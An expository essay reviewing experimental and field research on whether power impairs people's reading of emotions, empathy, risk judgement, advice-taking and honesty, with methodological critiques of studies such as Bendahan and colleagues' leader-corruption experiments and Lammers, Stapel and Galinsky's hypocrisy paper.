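*Social Power and Recognition of Emotional Prosody* (Uskul, Paulmann and Weick, 2016) tested whether power affects how well people recognise emotion from tone of voice. In the first study, 99 students filled in a questionnaire about their sense of power, then listened to 196 recordings of an actress speaking nonsense sentences, such as "Flotch deraded the downdary snat", and judged whether her tone was angry, disgusted, frightened, happy, surprised, sad or neutral. The words gave no clue to the emotion, so the students had to rely on the sound. Those with a high sense of power (one standard deviation above average) were about 4 percentage points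 less accurate than those with a low one, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

In the second study, 115 students did the same task after writing for five minutes about a memory of having power or of being powerless. Those who wrote about having power got 65.6% right, and those who wrote about being powerless got 73.6%, a *d* of about 0.73. The study had no neutral group, so Uskul and colleagues compared these scores with the average of about 73% in the first study, where nobody had done the writing task. The comparison suggests that recalling power lowered accuracy and that recalling powerlessness did not raise it. This evidence is only suggestive, because students were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

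Uskul and colleagues suggest that powerful people may pay less attention to fine detail in sounds, or that they may have made less effort on a task that offered them no benefit. The second explanation seems quite likely, since the task involved 196 nonsense sentences. Researchers could test it by paying participants for every correct answer. If the powerful group then did as well as the others, their lower scores were probably due to lack of effort.

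On this evidence, power has no consistent effect on how well people read emotions. The result for tone of voice is fairly large, but it depends mostly on recall priming and needs to be replicated.

### Sharing another person's feelings

In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) studied motor resonance, in which watching another person move activates some of the brain networks the watcher would use to make the same movement. They used recall priming, with a control group that wrote about the previous day, and then showed participants a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball.

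While participants watched someone squeeze a ball, the researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a brief magnetic pulse into the brain from a coil held against the head. A pulse over the area that controls the hand makes a hand muscle respond, and the response is stronger when that area is more ready to act. If watching the squeeze strengthens the response, the viewer's brain is to some extent mirroring the action. People who had recalled having power showed less of this mirroring than people who had recalled being powerless.

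*Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, from the Association for Psychological Science, presents this as evidence that feeling powerful can "impede the brain's empathic functioning". That goes well beyond what the researchers measured, which was how ready the brain was to move a hand. Nobody in the video was suffering or showing emotion, and the participants had no opportunity to help anyone. A viewer might show just as much resonance while watching a hand steal a wallet, without feeling sympathy for the thief.

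The experiment also needs repeating with more people, as The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reported. Other findings on copying are mixed. One study found that partners with less power came to share the emotions of partners with more, rather than the reverse. But *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* cites a 1990 experiment in which powerful people were more likely to display their subordinates' feelings than subordinates were to display theirs.

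Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues came much closer to measuring compassion in *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008). They put 118 students into same-sex pairs of strangers and measured each student's sense of power with a questionnaire. Each student then spent about five minutes telling their partner about something from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. Nearly a third of the stories were about death or serious illness, and others were about break-ups, divorces and family conflict. After each story, both students rated their own feelings, and the listener also rated how distressed the speaker had been.

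Listeners with a low sense of power felt more distress and compassion the more distressed the speaker felt, but neither feeling rose reliably with the speaker's distress among listeners with a high sense of power. Independent raters who knew nothing about the listeners judged that those with a high sense of power had heard slightly more intense stories, so milder stories don't explain their weaker response.

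The researchers also recorded a pattern in the heartbeat that tends to strengthen when people calm themselves. In powerful listeners, it strengthened as the speaker's distress increased. These listeners may have been calming themselves, which would mean they had probably noticed the distress, but the researchers consider this interpretation speculative.

Nobody in the study gained or lost power, so it cannot show that power reduced compassion. People who feel powerful may be more confident or have more friends, and either might make them calmer and less eager to bond with a stranger. The students also had no control over each other. But a general sense of power tends to last, so in that respect the study may be closer to lasting power than experiments in which people spend a few minutes recalling a time they had power.

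### Caring enough to help

People who feel less compassion often help less, though a calm listener may give better advice than a tearful one. Van Kleef and colleagues did not measure whether anyone helped, and the two meta-analyses of approach and inhibition have conflicting results on whether power increases helping.

The kind of help might explain part of that disagreement. Van Kleef and colleagues cite a 1979 study in which people in a good mood helped more, except when the task was unpleasant. If power acts largely by making people feel good, as Sabey and colleagues' results suggest, powerful people may do pleasant favours readily and avoid unpleasant ones. Daniel might happily organise a birthday collection but put off talking to the colleague whose father is dying. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by giving people power and offering them both pleasant and unpleasant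 ways to help.

Power may also change how people see the help they receive. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite research in which power holders were less thankful for favours because they doubted the favours were sincere. Such doubts may be reasonable, since people do flatter those who control their pay, but a manager who sees self-interest behind every kindness has less reason to be kind in return.

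### Reduced ability or reduced motivation?

If some powerful people do attend less to others, they may have become less able to do so, or they may be as able as before but have less reason to try. If they lack only motivation, they should improve as soon as understanding someone matters to them, whereas if they have lost ability, they should still do badly.

Van Kleef and colleagues tried to determine whether power reduces people's ability to notice distress or their motivation to respond to it. If it reduced ability, powerful listeners should have been worse at judging how distressed the speaker was. The two groups were about equally accurate, with a correlation between the speaker's distress and the listener's estimate of it of 0.22 among powerful listeners and 0.24 among the others. But powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the speaker, and the speakers felt less connected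 to them. After the researchers statistically controlled for this interest, the relationship between the speaker's distress and the listener's own feelings disappeared among less powerful listeners as well. They concluded that motivation was the most plausible explanation.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With about 59 listeners in each group, either correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from roughly zero to 0.45, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. The students also rated their interest in each other after the conversations, so listeners may have lost interest in the speaker because they felt little compassion, rather than the reverse.

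Other findings favour motivation as the explanation. Schmid Mast and colleagues describe research in which people who held power illegitimately were quicker to recognise anger than people who held it legitimately. Noticing anger is useful to someone who might lose their position. Van Kleef and colleagues mention work on conflict in which powerful people responded to an opponent's emotions when doing so could further their own goals, which they could not have done if they had lost the ability to read emotions. Inzlicht, one of the researchers on the brain-stimulation experiment, told The Varsity that everyone has the mental equipment for empathy and that using it depends on motivation.

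How people think about their power seems to matter too. Schmid Mast and colleagues conclude that those who see power as a responsibility towards others tend to read people more accurately than those who see it as an opportunity to gain more for themselves. In the 2015 meta-analysis, people with a dominant but empathic and responsible personality were better at reading others. People with an egoistic, aggressive kind of dominance were somewhat worse, though that result could have been due to chance.

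When people with power pay less attention to others, reduced motivation explains it better than reduced ability. Two ward managers may have the same authority and workload. If power reduced the ability to read people, it should affect both. But a manager who believes she must answer for her staff's welfare has more reason to notice who is exhausted than one who sees the job as a step towards a better position.

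This evidence does not establish that adopting a sense of responsibility makes people read others more accurately. The meta-analysis compared people with different personalities, and considerate people may have been good at reading others before they had any power. A better test would randomly assign new managers to training that presents their job as either a responsibility or an opportunity, and compare their accuracy before and after. Côté, Kraus and colleagues reported in 2011 that power strengthens the link between concern for others and accuracy in reading them. If that holds up, power might make a caring person more perceptive but not a selfish one.

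Fiske's theory also allows that powerful people may be less attentive because they are short of time, which doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. A manager with 80 staff may be perceptive and well-meaning and still miss that one of them is in trouble. Having fewer staff would help that manager more than taking a course on empathy.

If motivation is the main cause, a power holder's attention can recover quickly, but only if something gives them a reason to attend. Fear of losing power gives them a reason to watch for anger, but not necessarily for grief or exhaustion, and a person whose advantage nobody could take away would lack even that reason. Their ability to read others might also decline eventually, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether years of inattention have that effect. Those years would certainly leave them knowing less about the people around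 them. After ten years in charge of the rota, Daniel might still recognise fear in a colleague's voice but not know what she is afraid of, because she may have stopped telling him.

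## Does power make people take more risks?

A manager whose staff have stopped telling him things knows less about what could go wrong, so he may take risks even if he doesn't like risk. Power might also change how a person weighs a gamble, in either direction. People with power have reason to be cautious because they have more to lose, and those without it may gamble because they have little to lose. But according to the approach-inhibition theory, power makes people more sensitive to rewards and less sensitive to threats, which would lead them to take more risks.

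### Optimism about danger

In *Power Optimism and Risk Taking* (2006), Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky reported five studies of students that support the theory. A summary on Newswise describes what the students did.

In the first study, students estimated how likely various events were to happen to them. Those who felt more powerful were more optimistic about enjoying their first job and avoiding gum disease, which they could partly influence, and also about avoiding turbulence on a plane, which they could not. This study only measured how powerful people felt, so it may only show that cheerful people feel powerful. The second study put some students in a high-power frame of mind and others in a low-power one. The high-power group gave more optimistic estimates of dangers such as floods, fires and heart disease.

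In the third study, students had to choose a plan for a car manufacturer that must close plants and lay off workers. In the usual version of this problem, one plan is certain to save one plant out of three, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all three and otherwise saves none. Both plans save one plant on average, so preferring the gamble shows an appetite for risk. Anderson and Galinsky prompted some students to think about power without the students realising it, and this group chose the riskier plan more often than the neutral and low-power groups did. Describing the outcomes as gains or as losses had a separate effect.

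In the fourth study, students in a high-power frame of mind saw less danger in sex without a condom and said they were more willing to have it. In the fifth, pairs of students played a job candidate and a recruiter, and those who felt more powerful revealed more of what they wanted from the deal. Revealing this is risky because the other side can exploit it, but it can also help both sides find a better agreement. Anderson pointed out that people who feel weak may hold back too much, while people with a huge advantage may reveal everything and "get taken to the cleaners".

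Anderson and Galinsky concluded that power led people to take risks by making them optimistic about the risks, rather than through belief in their own abilities. For example, a powerful driver might speed because she underestimates how common crashes are, rather than because she overestimates how well she drives. But there is little evidence about what people actually do. The abstract says that people in the condom study acted in a risk-seeking way, although they only said what they would do.

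### Gambling for real rewards

Later studies by a Polish team gave participants something to lose. In *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022) assigned working adults to different roles. One group judged sentences another person had written and decided whether that person would get extra points, which could be exchanged for prizes. A second group learned that somebody else would judge their sentences and decide on their points. A control group wrote sentences that nobody would judge.

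Everyone then divided an imaginary 10,000 zloty between a safe account and a stock. People who kept everything in the account earned four points, and people who invested earned between one and seven. In the first decision, the group with power put 59% into the stock, compared with 50% for the control group and 40% for the group without power. In ten separate choices between lotteries, the three groups picked the riskier one an average of 6.4, 5.2 and 4.4 times, respectively. Controlling a stranger's points didn't give anyone a new way to invest, so these differences look like a change effect, though a brief one. About half of the gap between the groups with and without power arose because the group without power took less risk than the control group.

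The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers excluded 17 people for making irrational choices in the lotteries, and the group sizes before and after show that 15 of them came from the group with power. Some of these choices were extremely cautious, such as turning down a larger payment that was certain. In the worst case, if all 15 had put nothing into the stock, the average for the group with power would have been about 53%, compared with 50% for the control group, who had no particular role. That would remove most of the difference between the two groups.

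The experiment also complicates Anderson and Galinsky's explanation. People with power felt more optimistic in general, but they did not rate the investments or lotteries as less risky than the other groups did. In an earlier survey of 328 people by the same researchers, those who felt powerful did see less risk. Power may make people expect things to turn out well without making them think a particular bet is safe. However, participants rated the risk after choosing, and having just made a bold choice may lead someone to describe it as risky.

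An earlier experiment with 645 people, reported in *How Power Influences Decision-Makers' Investment Behavior* (Sekścińska and Rudzinska-Wojciechowska, 2021), supports the basic finding. It compared the power to reward someone with the power to punish them by taking points away. Participants made three investments in a row, and the researchers fixed the results so that the stock first fell and then rose. The table gives the average amount, out of 10,000 zloty, that each group put into the stock.

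| Group | First choice | After the loss | After the later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could reward someone | 5,015 | 4,821 | 6,313 |
| Could punish someone | 4,947 | 4,754 | 6,580 |
| Control | 4,129 | 3,452 | 4,436 |
| Someone could reward them | 3,376 | 2,109 | 2,622 |
| Someone could punish them | 3,358 | 2,123 | 2,641 |

After the loss, people with power cut their investment by less than 200 zloty, the control group by nearly 700, and people subject to someone else's power by more than 1,200. People with power took bigger risks to begin with and also responded less to a first loss. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the weaker response to losses could matter more than the initial boldness, because a person who reacts to losses can correct an overoptimistic start.

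The two experiments used the same research panel and offered small prizes, so another team should repeat them with larger stakes. They are still better evidence than studies that only change people's posture. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists a failed replication in which neither an expansive posture nor eye gaze affected a gambling decision. The posture made people feel less powerful, so the result is little evidence about the effects of power itself.

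### Why powerful people might misjudge a risk

Optimism is a rather general explanation, and researchers have also proposed more specific errors, such as a belief that one can control chance. In *Illusory Control* (2009), Nathanael Fast and colleagues asked some participants to recall having power and others to recall lacking it, while a third group recalled neither. They then offered participants a reward for correctly predicting the roll of a die, which participants could roll themselves or let the experimenter roll. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with fewer than 70% of those in the other two groups.

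Rolling the die yourself doesn't change your odds. Some participants may just have wanted to join in, and the approach-inhibition theory would predict that powerful people act more readily whatever they believe about dice. A better test would charge a small fee to roll, so that anyone who chose to roll would be giving up money for control that didn't improve their odds.

Fast and another team did find costly errors in *Power and Overconfident Decision Making* (2012). In one experiment, people who felt powerful bet more on the accuracy of their own knowledge and lost money as a result. Across five experiments, the team used recall priming, a measure of people's power at work and assigned roles. The sense of power, rather than mood, explained the overconfidence, which fits poorly with the 2025 meta-analysis that found power acting mainly through feelings. The effect disappeared when powerful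 people felt incompetent in the area where they had power. A new minister who knows that she doesn't understand her department may therefore make safer decisions than one who has begun to feel competent.

Overconfident people have less reason to listen to anyone else. Researchers measure how much a person listens with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

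Suppose Daniel thinks the ward needs 12 nurses over a holiday weekend. An experienced colleague says 20, and he settles on 14. He has moved 2 of the 8 nurses between their estimates, so his weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored her, and 1 would mean he adopted her estimate.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of how power affects advice taking. One surveyed professionals whose coworkers rated how well they took advice, one gave an estimation task to people who reported their own power, and two were experiments that manipulated power. In all four, people with more power took less advice, and greater confidence in their own judgement helped to explain why. In the last experiment, their final answers were also less accurate. The lower accuracy matters because ignoring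 advice isn't always a mistake. People who know more than their advisers should give the advice little weight, and people who have earned promotion often do know more.

Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found in 2012 that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices, whereas other people gave experts' advice more weight. This is hard to defend as justified confidence, since even a well-informed person would have more to learn from an expert than from a novice. Feelings of competition with the adviser played a part. When the researchers led powerful people to feel cooperative, those people gave experts' advice more weight, so how an adviser and a boss see their relationship may matter as much as the quality of the advice.

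In four studies published in 2010, Mario Weick and Ana Guinote found that people who felt powerful made more optimistic and less accurate predictions of how long tasks would take. They attributed this to a narrow focus on the goal, at the expense of attention to possible delays. For example, a mayor who thinks constantly about opening a new bridge may give little thought to permits, weather or the delays in building the last one.

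These errors could easily reinforce one another. An overconfident mayor might ignore an engineer who doubts that a bridge will open on time, and then commit money on the assumption that it will. But most of these experiments tested each error separately and briefly, and several relied on recall priming, so it is unclear how strongly the errors would combine in someone who had held office for years.

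### When power makes people cautious

Some people with power protect what they have. Jon Maner and colleagues reported in 2007 that people with a strong desire for power made more cautious decisions once they held it. They had reason to prefer the status quo, since a risky choice might upset an arrangement that suited them.

The same sort of person may be bold while still seeking power. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong motive to dominate others were more likely to take risks and to judge them beneficial. The two findings are compatible, because an ambitious deputy may gamble to become leader and then avoid every controversial decision to keep the position.

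Risk-taking also depends on whether people's power, or lack of it, is stable. In *Something to Lose and Nothing to Gain* (2011), Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky tested this with a business decision, a game of blackjack and a task in which people earn money for each pump of a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. People with unstable power took more risks than people with stable power. Among people without power, those with no prospect of gaining it took more risks than those who had one.

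Jordan and colleagues attributed this to stress. People with unstable power and people with no hope of gaining power both showed more physical arousal, and when the researchers created stress directly, people took more risks. These results conflict with approach-inhibition theory, which predicts that people become more careful when their power is threatened. They also differ from Maner and colleagues' findings, although someone who wants to keep power might be cautious about ordinary decisions but gamble when a rival is about to replace them.

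A power holder whom nobody can remove would have no reason to gamble to save their position, and would be free of that source of stress. But they would also have no need to play safe to keep it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that security corrects overconfidence or makes people listen to experts. Jordan and colleagues showed that secure holders took fewer risks than insecure ones, but not that they took fewer than they would have as ordinary citizens, so we can't conclude that a permanent ruler would be cautious.

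Removal does more than frighten people. It also stops someone who keeps making bad bets from making more. Suppose each major decision by a ruler carries a 2% chance of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in 50 decisions is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If power raised the risk of each decision to only 2.5%, the figure would be 72%. In both cases the number of decisions does more damage than the change in the person, and a ruler whom others can dismiss after an early failure will make fewer of them.

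### Overconfident chief executives

Chief executives hold power for years, and their financial decisions leave records. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred overconfidence from those records. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Because an executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend heavily on the company, a prudent executive will usually use the options once the share price has risen well above the fixed price, then sell the shares and spread the money across other investments.

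One of Malmendier and Tate's measures counts executives as overconfident if they kept a stock option into its final year even though the share price was at least 40% above the fixed price at which the option let them buy. These executives were betting their own money that the company would continue to do well under them. Waiting didn't generally earn them more than the wider stock market would have, which makes it less likely that they were acting on inside information.

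Overconfident executives invested more when their company had plenty of cash and cut back when it would have had to raise money from outside. Malmendier and Tate attribute this to such executives overrating their own projects and therefore thinking outside investors undervalue the company. In a second paper, *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), they found that the odds of an overconfident executive buying another company were 65% higher. If 10% of other executives made a purchase in a given year, about 15% of the overconfident ones would. When an overconfident executive announced a deal, the buyer's share price fell by about 0.9% on average, compared with 0.12% for other executives, so investors seem to have thought these purchases were worse.

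These findings don't show that being a chief executive made anyone overconfident, because the measure classifies people who already have the job and has no equivalent for the years before they got it. Boards may prefer confident candidates, and they may also reward luck unintentionally. For example, a firm might have 40 managers, of whom 20 run their divisions steadily and 20 make large bets that succeed half the time. About ten bets will succeed. If the firm promotes the managers with the best results, its next ten senior executives will all be people whose large bets have just succeeded, and they will have good reason to trust their own judgement before they gain any more power.

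Studies that measure executives' power instead of their confidence have a similar difficulty. Sekścińska and Rudzinska-Wojciechowska cite research that links the power of bank chief executives to misconduct, greater risk and specialising in subprime loans, which have a high risk of default. A bank that wants an aggressive strategy may hire an aggressive chief executive and give that person wide discretion. Researchers could test whether power changes how much risk managers take by comparing those who narrowly won promotion with those who narrowly missed it, as they do with election candidates.

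### Who bears the loss?

Most of the experiments test only whether people take risks with their own money or points. The Polish participants, for instance, could lose only their own points. An executive also risks her own money when she holds on to her stock options, but when she buys another company, she risks mostly shareholders' money, along with the jobs of people she has never met.

The difference matters because someone can take reckless risks with other people's welfare while judging the odds perfectly. Suppose a project will gain 100 million dollars with a probability of 40% and lose 100 million with a probability of 60%. On average it loses 20 million. Now suppose the person in charge personally receives 10% of any gain and bears 2% of any loss. Her own expected result, in millions of dollars, is

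(0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 2) = 2.8

She gains by going ahead, and would still gain at any chance of success above one in six. The project is worthwhile for everyone together only if that chance is above one in two.

Overconfidence makes a leader misjudge the odds, and power can also change how much of the loss she bears. If she could not be dismissed, a failed gamble would no longer put her job at risk, which would encourage her to take worse gambles even if her character and judgement stayed the same. That would be an opportunity effect, and better forecasts would do little to stop it because she had already judged the odds correctly.

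Anderson and Galinsky found that power had a weaker effect on risk-taking when powerful people felt responsible. Responsibility might make them check the odds more carefully, and it might also make them count other people's losses as a reason to hold back. Researchers could separate these two effects by offering powerful people identical gambles, some with their own money and some with a stranger's, and asking them to estimate the chance of success each time. If they gambled more with the stranger's money while giving the same estimates, the reason would be that they cared less about the stranger's losses.

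## Do people with power break rules more often?

A person who gambles recklessly with other people's money may break no rule, but someone who cheats, takes a bribe or exempts herself from a law usually knows that others would object. Power also lets people break rules they had no chance to break before, as promotion did for Ruth, so the most useful studies either give everyone the same chance to misbehave or vary that chance deliberately.

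### Supervisors who controlled pay

The psychologist David Kipnis published one of the first experiments on the subject, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. According to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013), 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated company. Half the students could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer them to other jobs, while the other half could only use persuasion. The workers were imaginary, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance.

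The supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence the workers, or about 14 each, more than the other supervisors made. Only 32 of these attempts relied on persuasion. These supervisors also rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the less they valued them. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, 35% said yes, compared with 79% of the supervisors without powers. If each group had 14 members, those percentages represent 5 and 11 people.

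The students who used pay to motivate the workers weren't abusing their power, since Kipnis had told them they could. The other group didn't have this option, which explains the difference in methods. The students' ratings of the workers and their willingness to meet them for coffee are more informative, because both groups had the same choices there.

Kipnis's results also suggest how the change might happen. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely as those with powers to attribute workers' effort to the workers' own motivation. Those with powers tended to attribute it to something external, such as pay. A boss who gets results with bonuses and threats may come to believe his staff would do nothing otherwise, and think less of them for it.

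MacLellan tried to repeat Kipnis's experiment in a pilot with seven students. Only 2 of their 28 attempts to motivate the workers involved a threat of punishment, so MacLellan concluded that managers had become reluctant to use their power. But every student who could give raises offered one, and raises were among the powers that Kipnis had studied. Seven people were also too few to show whether managers had changed.

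Some evidence comes from real workplaces. Foulk's *Being the boss* describes a study that followed 108 managers over ten workdays and made them feel powerful on some of those days. On the powerful days, managers reported behaving more abusively towards coworkers and being treated more rudely by others. Each manager had the same job and staff throughout, so neither selection nor opportunity easily explains the difference. However, the study relied on the managers' own reports, and feeling powerful might make someone more willing to admit to shouting at a colleague, or quicker to see an ordinary reply as rude.

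The most famous study of power and cruelty is poor evidence that a uniform and some authority are enough to make ordinary people cruel. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and ended the experiment after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the project's archives and interviews with participants to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and that the guards knew what results the experimenters wanted. The guards' cruelty may therefore show how people follow instructions.

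### Strict with others, lenient with themselves

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported five experiments which seemed to show that power encourages people to break the rules they enforce on others.

In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it. Half of them then rolled two ten-sided dice in private to decide how many tickets they would get in a cash lottery, and reported the result themselves. Honest reports should average about 50. Students who had recalled power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled powerlessness. The other half judged whether it was acceptable for people to overstate their travel expenses. Those who had recalled power were stricter, though this difference could have been due to chance. Everyone who rolled the dice had the same opportunity to lie, but each group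 had only about 15 students, and without a neutral group the experiment cannot show whether power encouraged cheating or powerlessness discouraged it.

In the next three experiments, students rated how acceptable a transgression was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (fully acceptable). Some imagined committing it themselves and others imagined someone else doing so.

| Transgression | High power: own | High power: others' | Low power: own | Low power: others' |
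|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late | 7.63 | 6.33 | 7.23 | 7.33 |
| Leaving extra wages off a tax return | 7.57 | 6.63 | 6.84 | 7.70 |
| Keeping an abandoned bicycle | 4.43 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 4.70 |

Students in the high-power groups excused themselves more readily than they excused others. Students in the low-power groups did the reverse for the tax return and the bicycle. Each student judged either their own conduct or someone else's, so the hypocrisy is a difference between the averages of separate groups. The tax and bicycle experiments relied on a recall task and a word puzzle, and attempts to repeat other findings with such methods have often failed. Only the speeding experiment assigned roles, with a "prime minister" directing "civil servants", and its result fell just short of statistical significance.

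The fifth experiment asked students to recall having power they felt entitled to or power they did not. Those who recalled deserved power rated keeping the bicycle as more acceptable for themselves (6.90) than for others (5.09). Those who recalled undeserved power were harder on themselves, rating it 3.87 for themselves and 6.00 for others. The researchers concluded that power produces hypocrisy when people feel entitled to it. This would be worrying for anyone who gained a large advantage through talent or hard work, but it rests on groups of about 13 students.

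Another reason to be cautious about *Power Increases Hypocrisy* is that Diederik Stapel, one of its three authors, fabricated data on a large scale. Committees at three Dutch universities later found fraud in dozens of his publications. Journals do not appear to have retracted this paper, but that does not confirm that its data are genuine. The accepted manuscript also contains inconsistent figures. Its statistics imply 72 participants in the tax experiment at one point and 88 at another, and either 74 or 42 in the bicycle experiment. These may be typing errors, because 88 and 42 fit the total that the manuscript gives. The findings deserve little weight until an independent team replicates them with far more people.

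All five experiments also left out people with a middling amount of power. Only 30 of the 557 studies of hierarchy that Anicich (2016) reviewed in *The Psychological Experience of Middle-Power in Social Hierarchies* gave any information about them. He reports that these people behaved more ethically than those with more or less power. If he is right, a study that compares the top with the bottom could find no difference in honesty even though both groups behave worse than the people between them. Ordinary employees who moved from the middle to either the top or the bottom would then become less honest on average.

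### Leaders who divided real money

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) came closer than any other paper to studying corruption in a laboratory. Its experiments gave randomly chosen leaders real control over other people's pay and a chance to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

The first experiment involved 478 business students in Switzerland, of whom 162 became leaders. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190, and the researchers later exchanged points for money. A leader could keep this split or choose a fairer one, giving up 10 points so that a follower gained 20. A third option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers. Both selfish options reduced the group's total, because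 the followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

The researchers varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and either three options or four. Each leader made a single anonymous decision while the followers sat in the same room. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would choose a selfish option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
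| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders made selfish choices more often when they had more followers, and also when they had more options. Both effects were large and about the same size. The leaders earned an average of $15.60 for about 15 minutes, so the choice mattered more to them than most laboratory decisions do.

The second experiment added a social norm and a series of decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students how a responsible leader should divide the money. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose the fairer split, and 3% said the leader should take more at the follower's expense. The researchers announced these results to everyone, so any leader who later made a selfish choice knew that nearly the whole group disapproved.

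The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. In the first stage, every leader had one follower and three options. The default gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, while the selfish option gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. The researchers then increased the power of 72 randomly chosen leaders. These leaders gained two more followers in the second stage. In the third, they gained an option that gave them 150 extra points but cut each follower's pay to 10. Conditions for the other 96 leaders did not change.

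Among leaders who had earlier said that a responsible leader should not take the selfish option, 47% of those with constant power never chose it in the last two stages. Only 19% of those who gained power held to what they had said. The chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage changed as follows:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
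| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. They explain this with a simple model, in which a leader's satisfaction depends on money and on the discomfort of breaking a norm:

satisfaction = money − *c* × (amount taken beyond the norm)

Here *c* is the discomfort, measured in dollars, that the leader feels for each unit taken beyond what others accept. Suppose each extra unit brings the leader one dollar. If *c* is 1.2, the discomfort of taking more outweighs the dollar gained, so the leader stops at the norm. If power lowers *c* to 0.8, the leader will take as much as possible. That fall in *c* would be a change effect.

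But the experiment does not measure *c*, and the results could arise without any change in it. Some people find it uncomfortable to break a norm, however little they take. A leader whose discomfort is worth 100 points, whatever the sum, would refuse 50 extra points and accept 150, with no change in her character between the first stage and the third. The timing somewhat supports this explanation. When leaders gained followers in the second stage, selfish choices rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. They rose sharply in the third stage, when the most a leader could gain from a selfish choice tripled.

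Extra followers also complicate the results because they spread the harm. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, whereas three followers lost 20 each. Someone who cares mainly about not hurting any one person badly would find it easier to take the points from three followers. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to an official who steals from taxpayers, each of whom loses very little. The comparison is apt because many real positions of power spread harm thinly, so an official may do enormous damage without ever facing anyone who has lost much.

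They also suggest a better experiment, in which a leader keeps the same follower and the same options throughout but gains more followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then started treating the first follower worse, a larger temptation could not explain the change. This experiment would come closest to answering whether Ruth, once in charge of the permit office, would also start cheating people she could always have cheated.

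Among leaders whose power stayed constant, just over half of those who had rejected the selfish option in the poll chose it at least once in the last two stages, so a little power over one stranger was enough for many of them to break their word. But they did not get steadily worse, which suggests that the other leaders became more selfish because of the added power or temptation, and probably not because of repetition alone. The experiment covered only fifteen decisions in one sitting, so it is a poor guide to how an official changes over many years.

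Several weeks before the experiment, the students had filled out a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. More honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power. They conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption, which may be too pessimistic. If power makes honest and dishonest leaders more selfish by the same amount, the honest ones still end up taking less, because they took less to begin with. With only 72 leaders gaining power, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate protective effect.

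Testosterone seemed to strengthen the effect of power. The researchers measured it in the students' saliva and found that gaining power increased selfish choices at both high and low levels, but the effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high levels (one standard deviation above average) as in those with low levels (one below). They expected this difference because other studies had linked testosterone with greater sensitivity to rewards and less to punishment. But they did not raise anyone's testosterone, so some other trait that tends to accompany it could be responsible. Men in the study had on average more than five times as much testosterone as women, which makes its role hard to separate from other differences between the sexes, although two ways of adjusting for sex gave nearly the same answer.

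Mead et al. (2018) built on this finding and proposed that narcissism links power to corruption. They suggested that gaining power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic, particularly by making them feel entitled to exploit others. That would be a change in the person, whereas the decisions in the money game could reflect either such a change or a greater temptation.

### Are rich people less honest?

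Researchers sometimes use wealth or social class as a stand-in for power. Bendahan and colleagues, for example, cite *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, which Paul Piff and colleagues published in 2012, as part of their evidence. In two of its seven studies, observers at road junctions in the San Francisco Bay Area found that drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in front of other vehicles and to drive on when a pedestrian was waiting to cross. In another study, participants led to think of themselves as upper class took more sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children.

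A car is a crude measure of class, and neither class nor an expensive car gives a driver power over a pedestrian's livelihood. Stefan Trautmann, Gijs van de Kuilen and Richard Zeckhauser (2013), in *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior*, examined a large sample of the Dutch population and found no general tendency for people of higher class to behave worse. The differences depended on how they measured class and which conduct they looked at. Anicich again reports that people in the middle behaved best, which would help to explain why studies disagree when they assume that behavior changes steadily from poor to rich.

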